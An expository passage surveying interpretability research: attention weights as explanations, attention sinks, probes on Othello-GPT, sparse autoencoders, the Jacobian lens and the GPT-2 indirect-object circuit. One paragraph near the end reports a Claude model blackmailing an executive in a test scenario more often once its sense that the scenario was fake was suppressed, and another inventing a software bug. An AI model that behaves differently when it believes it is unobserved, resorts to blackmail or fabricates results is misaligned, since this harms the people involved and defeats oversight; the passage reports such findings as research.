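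Serrano and Smith then erased items one at a time, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the decision changed. If attention identified the items behind a decision, no other ranking should change it with fewer erasures, but ranking by gradient often did. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of these models, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on more than half of all test texts. Multiplying each weight by its gradient worked about as well as using the gradient alone.

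Models without such mixing were again the exception. Their decisions changed after far fewer erasures, and attention ranked items as well as gradients did, or better. Both papers therefore trace much of the problem to the layer beneath attention. After a BiLSTM has run, the vector at each position contains information from the whole text, but a heat map assigns that vector's attention weight to the single word at that position.

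### Adversaries that are whole models

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace found their alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them and searched for alternatives for each text separately, without showing that any single model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be correct without being the only one possible.

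Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention by training versions that gave every word equal weight. On the diabetes task, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. It fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics. If a model hardly uses its attention weights, changing them shouldn't be expected to matter. Jain and Wallace had measured their lowest correlations on the hockey and baseball posts, so those correlations are weak evidence about models that do rely on attention.

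In another experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention weights vary without an adversary by training eight copies of each model from different random starting points. The weights were similar across copies for short film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes it less impressive that an adversary could change the weights for those patients.

They then trained complete adversarial models to match the original's predictions on every text while attending to different words. This is harder than Jain and Wallace's task, and the adversaries lost more accuracy for the same change in attention. On IMDB they still succeeded almost completely. One adversary reached an F1 of 0.905 against the original's 0.902, while its attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. A copy trained only to match the predictions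 had a divergence of 0.043. On the diabetes task, F1 did not fall at a divergence of 0.409, but it dropped to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646.

Finally, they tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, and made it combine the words using weights from various sources. Its F1 scores were:

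| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Weights from the original model | Weights from an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights pick out informative words. It performed much worse with the adversarial weights, except on anaemia, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original.

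Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that ordinary attention captures something real about the relation between words and labels. That conclusion is fair, but it concerns how useful the weights are to a second model. The test never changes the first model to see which words it relied on. The IMDB adversary also supports the opposite side, because it shows that people can train models whose attention weights don't reflect the words they use. It classified reviews as accurately as the original model, and its own attention component produced its weights, yet those weights were a worse guide to the informative words than no weighting at all.

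The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the low correlations convincing and confirmed that adversarial attention exists for some tasks. They concluded that attention can be a plausible explanation, but that anyone who wants the one faithful explanation of a prediction should be cautious. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes a more practical response from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers needed attention to be faithful when there were already methods designed to measure a word's importance.

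### What the weights omit in a transformer

In the recurrent classifiers, the same vector determined a word's weight and entered the weighted sum. A transformer uses separate keys and values, so a token can receive a large weight but add almost nothing to the head's output, as in the earlier example with tokens A and B.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that the length of value vectors in BERT affects how much ordinary words contribute, as well as separators. Averaged over all heads, rarer words had longer value vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. Common words such as "the" therefore contribute less because their vectors are shorter, which an attention map doesn't show. Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a transformer to translate German into English and tried to identify which German word each English word came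 from. Attention weights multiplied by vector length gave more accurate matches than the weights alone.

The problem that Serrano and Smith found in recurrent networks also occurs at every layer of a transformer, and vector length doesn't solve it. Suppose that in "The Colosseum is in", a first-layer head copies information about the landmark to the position of "is". A second-layer head then gives "is" a weight of 0.9 when it computes the vector at "in". A map of the second head's weights highlights "is", although the information that the head moves came from "Colosseum".

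One response is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace weight back to the input. If the first head gave "Colosseum" a weight of 0.9 and a later head gave "is" the same weight, the path from "Colosseum" through "is" gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But rollout still ignores the values, and it leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which can amplify or erase a head's output. It also doesn't capture a token's influence on the attention weights. A word can change the answer by altering a query, which changes where a head attends, without passing along any of its own content.

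### Attention sinks

In large language models, the token that gets the most attention is often the least informative. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, almost 80 percent of the attention goes to the first token. That token is usually a marker for the beginning of the text and has no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

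Sinks follow from the arithmetic of the softmax. A head's weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move still has to put its attention somewhere. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains with a short inequality why a token with a short value vector is a good place:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j \Big\rVert \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \lVert v_j \rVert$$

If most of the weight falls on tokens whose vectors $v_j$ are short, the head's output is short too, and adding it changes the residual stream little.

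Barbero and colleagues examine a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head works like an if-else statement that does almost nothing by default.

However, attending to the sink still adds something to the head's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured sinks in five models and found that the sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one in the same head. If a head gives the sink a weight of 0.8 and ordinary value vectors have length 1, then at a ratio of 0.05 the sink contributes a vector of length 0.04, and the other tokens together contribute at most 0.20. At a ratio of 0.30,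 the sink contributes 0.24 and may still be the largest term.

The first token in these models can't attend to any later one, so if it is always the same marker, its value vector is the same for every text and carries no information specific to the prompt. Only the attention weight on it varies. A large weight on this token, the attention sink, mostly indicates that the head is close to idle at the position attending to it.

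Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn attention sinks because too much mixing makes the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. In Gemma 7B, they replaced one word, for example "greatest" with "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much further when they removed the beginning marker. Removing a token the model normally receives may cause other disruption, so this experiment alone doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. But the theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they found both patterns. About 80 percent of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks.

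Cutting the first token out of the heat map and rescaling the rest is a common remedy, but it fails when there are sinks elsewhere. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), the first attention layer marks the first token, and a small set of neurons then greatly increases the length of its residual vector. The same neurons respond to a word repeated many times, and the repeated words also attract large attention weights. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found further sinks in the middle of long texts. In one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 look ordinary until layer 22, then closely resemble the sink at the start. Other models don't have these late sinks, so no fixed rule for cleaning up a heat map works for all models.

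An attention sink may not need a long residual vector. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) studied a version of GPT-2 Medium without layer normalisation. In the standard model, the first token's vector grows in length from about 500 to 3,600 in a single layer, while in the modified model it stays between roughly 300 and 500. The paper nonetheless suggests that the heads may keep some bias towards the first position. Researchers therefore can't reliably find sinks by looking only for unusually long vectors.

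### Attention and causal tests in current models

*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, still lists interpretability among the advantages of attention, on the grounds that the weights show which positions are relevant to the model's output.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) provides a recent counterexample. It studies prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word, and compares the runs in which the model obeys with those in which it fails. On the prompts that most strongly encouraged the forbidden word, the mention of that word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.012 in successful runs and 0.011 in failed ones. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. As far as average attention can measure, then, the model did not fail because it overlooked the instruction. But these weights are averaged over all heads and layers,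 so they could hide a difference in a few important heads.

Other researchers keep the weights but combine them with a measure of their effect. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, much as Serrano and Smith did, and average over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

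$$M = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell, h} A^{\ell h} \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(G^{\ell h})$$

$A^{\ell h}$ contains a head's attention weights, and $G^{\ell h}$ contains the gradients of the output with respect to those weights. The product of a weight and its gradient estimates how much the output would change if the weight were zero, assuming the model responds roughly linearly. The ReLU replaces negative gradients with zero, so the score leaves out tokens that lower the model's output for the predicted answer.

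Eggen and colleagues then divide the credit among tokens with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each player adds to every possible group of other players. An earlier proof established that attention weights can't themselves be Shapley values, but they can help define the game. In the simplest version, the value of a group of tokens is the sum of its entries in $M$ for the position from which the model makes its prediction. Each token then adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value is just its own entry. Eggen and colleagues are clear that the credit is faithful to this substitute game, which means it describes the model only as well as the game does.

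The more direct approach is to intervene on the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews work that removes or rescales whole heads, and concludes that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which interventions must then test. It reports that some heads with clear patterns are dispensable while others with obscure patterns are critical. Its summaries of older experiments need checking, though, because it credits Serrano and Smith with correlations measured on the heads of BERT, a model they did not test.

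Removing a head has the usual weaknesses of ablation. It also tests more than the attention pattern, because it removes the values along with the weights. In one of the successes that Kadem and Zheng describe, Basile and colleagues (2025) labelled heads by the vocabulary that best matched their outputs, then reduced toxic text by suppressing the heads with toxic labels. They chose the heads by their outputs to the residual stream, so the result doesn't show that those heads' attention patterns would explain anything.

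A researcher can test whether the output depends on a head's attention pattern by using a hook to overwrite the head's attention weights without changing its values, as Jain and Wallace did when they shuffled the weights. If the output changes, it depends on where that head attends. The researcher still has to find out what information the head moves and which later parts of the model use it, as others have tried to do by patching individual heads in GPT-2.

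## Othello-GPT: information that can be read from activations

To find out what information an activation contains, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activation. They run the model on inputs for which they already know the property, such as each word's part of speech, and use a hook to record the activations at one layer. They then train the probe on these recordings, keeping the model's weights fixed, and test it on recordings not used in training.

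The simplest classifier is a linear probe. For an activation vector $x$, it computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$, so the score for each possible answer is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x))$. It can find information stored nonlinearly, but it can also compute things that the model never did.

A probe can find information in a model's activations even if the model never uses it. A transformer that plays the board game Othello has become the standard case for studying whether a model uses the information a probe finds, because researchers know the exact state of the board after every move.

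### A transformer that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier ones. Each token named one of the 60 squares on which players can place a disc, and the model never received the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy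 on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. These are the error rates after the seventh layer, including a model trained on about 112,000 championship games:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random weights | 28.7% | 26.2% |
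| Trained on championship games | 23.8% | 11.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 22.2% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time. Probes on the untrained network do much better because even random weights preserve some information about which moves the players have made. Linear probes on the trained network do only a little better than those on the untrained one. The nonlinear probe's result is more impressive, because if the probe were working out the board from the moves by itself, it should also have done well on the untrained network. The comparison isn't perfect, since random weights may scramble the moves and make the probe's task harder.

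### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues changed the board that the probe read and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. They used the same loss function that had trained the probe, but adjusted the activation instead of the probe's weights:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p$ is the probe, $B'$ is the board with one square changed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The edit changed only the activation at the last position in the move list, but it had to be repeated at several successive layers because each new layer brought back some information about the original board.

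If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, for example, the researchers took the model's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 boards, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors per board, or about one wrong move in 17 boards, since each wrong move counts as two errors. Without the edit, the model averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the changed board.

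They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that can't occur in any legal game, and the intervention reduced the average error from 2.59 to 0.06. This makes it less likely that the intervention produced the desired answer by pushing the model into an unnatural state, which the first section explained can happen. The probe had learned only to read boards, yet editing through it made the model predict the moves that Othello's rules allow on boards the model had never encountered.

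### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear one in the same network by labeling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6 percent accuracy at its best layer, compared with about 75 percent with black and white labels.

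The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let $m$ be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let $p$ be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then the product $mp$, with +1 for black. Suppose a linear probe computes $am + bp + c$ and should give a positive number for black and a negative number for white. The scores for the two black cases, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, add up to $2c$, as do the scores for the two white cases, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The black cases therefore require $c$ to be positive, while the white cases require it to be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, even if the activations contain $m$ and $p$ perfectly.

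A failed probe may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong categories. (Baselines need care too. Nanda and colleagues report only about 35 percent accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network, while Li and colleagues' error rates imply more than 70 percent. Guessing the most common state of each square at each turn would give 61.8 percent, so the lower figure probably reflects a poorly trained probe.)

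The linear directions also made editing simpler. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream changed the owner of a disc. This edit averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without it. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

Nanda and colleagues also traced how the network computes which squares are empty. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about each played move to later positions, writing it in a direction nearly opposite to "empty" (average cosine similarity −0.86). A probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rises from 76.8 percent before these heads run to 98.9 percent after. This result is stronger than a probe or an edit alone because it connects the direction to the weights that produce it.

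### One board or many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found that this account is incomplete. For each position, they looked for the first layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly, and the first at which the unembedding matrix gave the right set of legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when they required the probe to read only 90 percent of the squares correctly, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

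One possible reason is that most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so simple rules are often enough. But edits after move 30 still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network was still using the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task, or that it computes a rough prediction early and uses the board to refine it later.

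The same question arises about how the network computes the board. An 8-layer transformer can't replay up to 60 moves one at a time, so it has to infer who owns each square largely in parallel. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear board probe works even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. This makes it plausible that the network also builds its board representation from many local cues, though a probe can't establish that.

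The model could also apply local rules after it has computed the board. Suppose a neuron activates when F4 is empty, E4 is yours and D4 is mine. Those three squares are enough to determine that F4 is a legal move, whatever is on the rest of the board. Many such neurons would form a set of local rules that read from a shared board representation, so local rules and a board representation are compatible. Editing experiments show that later layers read the board directions, but not whether those layers apply one general procedure or hundreds of special cases.

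Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiments to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99 percent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and found that the features were very similar across models. This is good evidence that the board representation isn't specific to one network, but it doesn't show how each model computes its moves.

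### Control tasks and erasure

Probe results are harder to interpret for language than for Othello. A probe that labels "walk" as a verb may be using grammatical information in the activation, or it may be identifying the word and applying the usual label it memorised for that word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to test how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as nonlinear ones at predicting parts of speech, but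 more selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike natural language. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe's control accuracy was 74.48 percent, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is harder to interpret when activations contain information that helps predict the random labels, and they usually do, because they identify the word and the word determines its label.

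*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. One control for this shortcut shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, so they detect more than position. The average margin in AUROC, where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1, was 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

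Even a highly selective probe can't show whether the model uses the information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) tested this by removing a property from BERT's representations and measuring how the model's word predictions changed. It found that high probe accuracy doesn't mean that the model uses the property to predict words. If a property lies along a single direction $v$ of length 1, the simplest way to erase it is to replace the representation $x$ with $x - (x \cdot v)v$, though a real property may take up several directions. Erasure can also remove other information that overlaps with the property, so a fair comparison is to erase the same number of random directions.

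### Interpretable features in random networks

Researchers must choose a property before training a probe, but they can use a sparse autoencoder to look for properties without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that expands an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, keeps only a few of them above zero, and reconstructs the original vector from those few. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature the model learned. They usually ask a language model to describe the texts that activate each latent.

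In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with autoencoders trained on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents and then used its descriptions to identify which highlighted tokens had activated each one.

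In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. This suggests that a high score requires little more than a consistent vector for each token, which a random network also provides. For example, a latent that responds to "serendipitous" can have an accurate description even if the network has learned nothing.

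In the random networks, most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained network they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The gap in description scores between trained and random networks was larger in small models. Trained networks may therefore contain more abstract features that the usual average score doesn't detect. Earlier work on chess models, where useful concepts don't correspond to rare tokens, had found that autoencoders extract much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

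Sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared only 30 percent of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as the list of features the model uses.

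### Words that a language model could say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations in a way that avoids both labels and autoencoders. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change at one layer would affect the words a model produces. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

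where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same or a later position. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word also gets its own direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that a few of these directions can build the J-space.

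The lens measures an average effect over many contexts, so a word in its output doesn't prove that the model is using that concept in the current prompt. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use these concepts by swapping them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens output at intermediate layers although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and exchanged the two amounts, the model answered "6". On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

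Swapping the hidden step (such as "spider") had to happen earlier in the network than swapping the answer (such as "8"), by a median of about 17 percent. This suggests that the model computes the answer from the hidden step, rather than the "spider" direction already containing some of the answer.

Another experiment directly compares what a probe can read with what the model uses. For each hidden concept, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe from the average activation over prompts that implied it, minus the average over all the concepts. They split this vector into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and the rest. They then swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

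| What they swapped | Swaps that produced the matching answer |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
| Part of the probe inside the J-space | 61% |
| Rest of the probe | 28% |
| Rest of the probe, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

Most of the variation the probe captured therefore had little effect on the answer by itself. The last row shows that even the 28 percent came mainly from later layers writing the new concept back into the J-space.

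The same information can also affect one task and not another. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in its lens readings whether it was naming the language, naming a famous author in that language, or continuing the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the first two answers, with Gabriel García Márquez becoming Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The test used only eight passages, but the difference was clear. A researcher who concluded from the lens readings that the model was relying on "Spanish" to continue the text would have been wrong.

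Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space as a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a small shared store that many brain processes can read. If so, one swap should work for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" did change the capital, the language and the continent in the model's answers. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps produced the matching answer, or 101 at double strength. The swaps are good evidence that a small set of word-like directions affects some kinds of reasoning, but weaker evidence for a single workspace that serves every task, since many swaps failed, especially those with numbers.

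Some of the more striking readings also have better evidence than others. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for these and related words cut the rate at which the model called the scenario a test from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This supports the claim that the representations affected the model's behaviour. In another transcript, "panic" appeared as Claude Opus 4.6 decided to invent a software bug. Gurnee and colleagues report no intervention on that reading, so it is plausible but untested.

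The lens can also miss concepts that the model is using, because it has directions only for single tokens, some of its readings make no sense to people, and well-practised computations can bypass the J-space. Outsiders can't attach hooks to Claude, but they can check the method on open models. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, does this with a small example.

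## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". Nobody built or trained the model to be interpretable, but researchers can attach hooks to all 144 of its attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this preference to 26 heads and described what each group of heads does. Other researchers have been testing their account since then.

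In the indirect object identification task, each prompt names two people and repeats one of them as the subject. The correct continuation is the name of the other person, the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small assigned the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one on 99.3 percent of 100,000 of these prompts. The correct name's logit was higher by an average of 3.56, a difference that makes it about 35 times as likely as the repeated name.

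A person could solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the 26 heads carry out this procedure.

### Path patching

Activation patching can show that an answer depends on a head, but the effect may pass through other heads on its way to the output. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure the influence of one head (the sender) on a chosen receiver, which can be the final logits or the queries, keys or values of later heads.

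For each prompt they made a corrupted version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so neither earlier name is the right answer. They then took three steps:

1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's corrupted output, holding all other heads at their original outputs. Save the value that arrives at the receiver.
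3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the saved value, and let the model recompute everything after it.

The resulting fall in the logit difference measures how much the answer depends on that route. Feed-forward blocks between sender and receiver recompute as usual, so the route can pass through them. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for heads that influenced the ones they had already found.

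### Seven classes of head

In the example prompt, "went" matters only because it comes right after the first "John", and the model makes its prediction at the last token, "to".

| Class | Heads | Position | Attends mainly to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Information about the name before "went" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the name occurred before |
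| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Where the name occurred before |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | "to" | Second "John" | A signal to avoid "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | "to" | Varies | Little, unless the Name Movers are missing |

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits, and patching the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference most. On average, these heads give the correct name an attention weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy any name they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of name tokens through each head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average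 head.

The next step was to find out why the Name Movers attend to "Mary". Patching the routes into their queries identified the four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject). Patching these routes made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-Inhibition Heads could identify the repeated name by its spelling or by its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts with different names, with the first two names swapped, or both. The results roughly fit

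$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. With both signals reversed, the formula predicts −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The model then preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position matters more than spelling, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the dominant signal as "don't attend to the first name" or "don't attend to the second", depending on where the subject appears.

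Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the S-Inhibition Heads' values and found that the position signal comes from the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with ones from prompts with altered positions caused at least 88 percent of the drop that patching the S-Inhibition Heads caused. Changing the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8 percent. Induction heads were already known to continue repeated sequences by attending to B after "A B … A" and raising its logit. In this circuit they supply a position instead, so a label based on their behavior in that earlier task would have been misleading.

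The evidence is weaker in the early layers. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the Duplicate Token Heads' weights compare tokens and copy positions. They also left every feed-forward block running. Removing all the blocks after the first layer made the model fail the task, so the 26 heads are only part of the computation.

### Negative and backup heads

An attention map would have been misleading about the Negative Name Movers. These heads attend to names much as the Name Movers do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, and patching them raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

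Wang and colleagues removed all three known Name Movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Path patching on the altered model showed that backup heads had taken over, an effect now known as self-repair. One of the Negative Name Movers also began to favour the correct name.

Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest replacements Backup Name Movers. Before the removal, four of them resembled weak Name Movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, may have caused this backup behaviour, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

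Redundancy of this kind can make an important part look idle. Suppose parts A and B can each produce a logit difference of 4, and the model uses the larger of their two values:

| Removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 4 |
| A and B | 0 |

A researcher who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters. Kadem and Zheng point out that in such cases a part's importance depends on which other parts are present. A and B are also equally good one-part circuits, and researchers have found many such rival circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

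### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three measures to catch such errors. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit $C$ work normally and mean ablation replaces every other head's output with its average over corrupted prompts. These prompts share the original's template, so the averages keep the sentence's grammar but remove the information about which name is repeated. For the full model $M$, $F(M) = 3.56$.

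- Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference.
- Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike after losing the same heads. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small.
- Minimality requires every head to matter in some situation. For each head $v$ there should be a set $K$ whose removal makes $v$ important, so that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

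In the two-part example, a circuit with only A is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing A leaves the circuit at 0 and the model at 4. A circuit with both parts is complete. It also passes the minimality test, because removing A changes the result once B is gone.

The circuit passed the easier completeness tests, in which Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model. But when they searched for the sets that made the two differ most, the scores differed by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's full score. The circuit therefore omits parts that can affect the answer once certain heads are removed. Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1 percent of the full score.

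Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, so it would have looked better on faithfulness alone. But removing whole classes of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete, and so a worse explanation than the full circuit.

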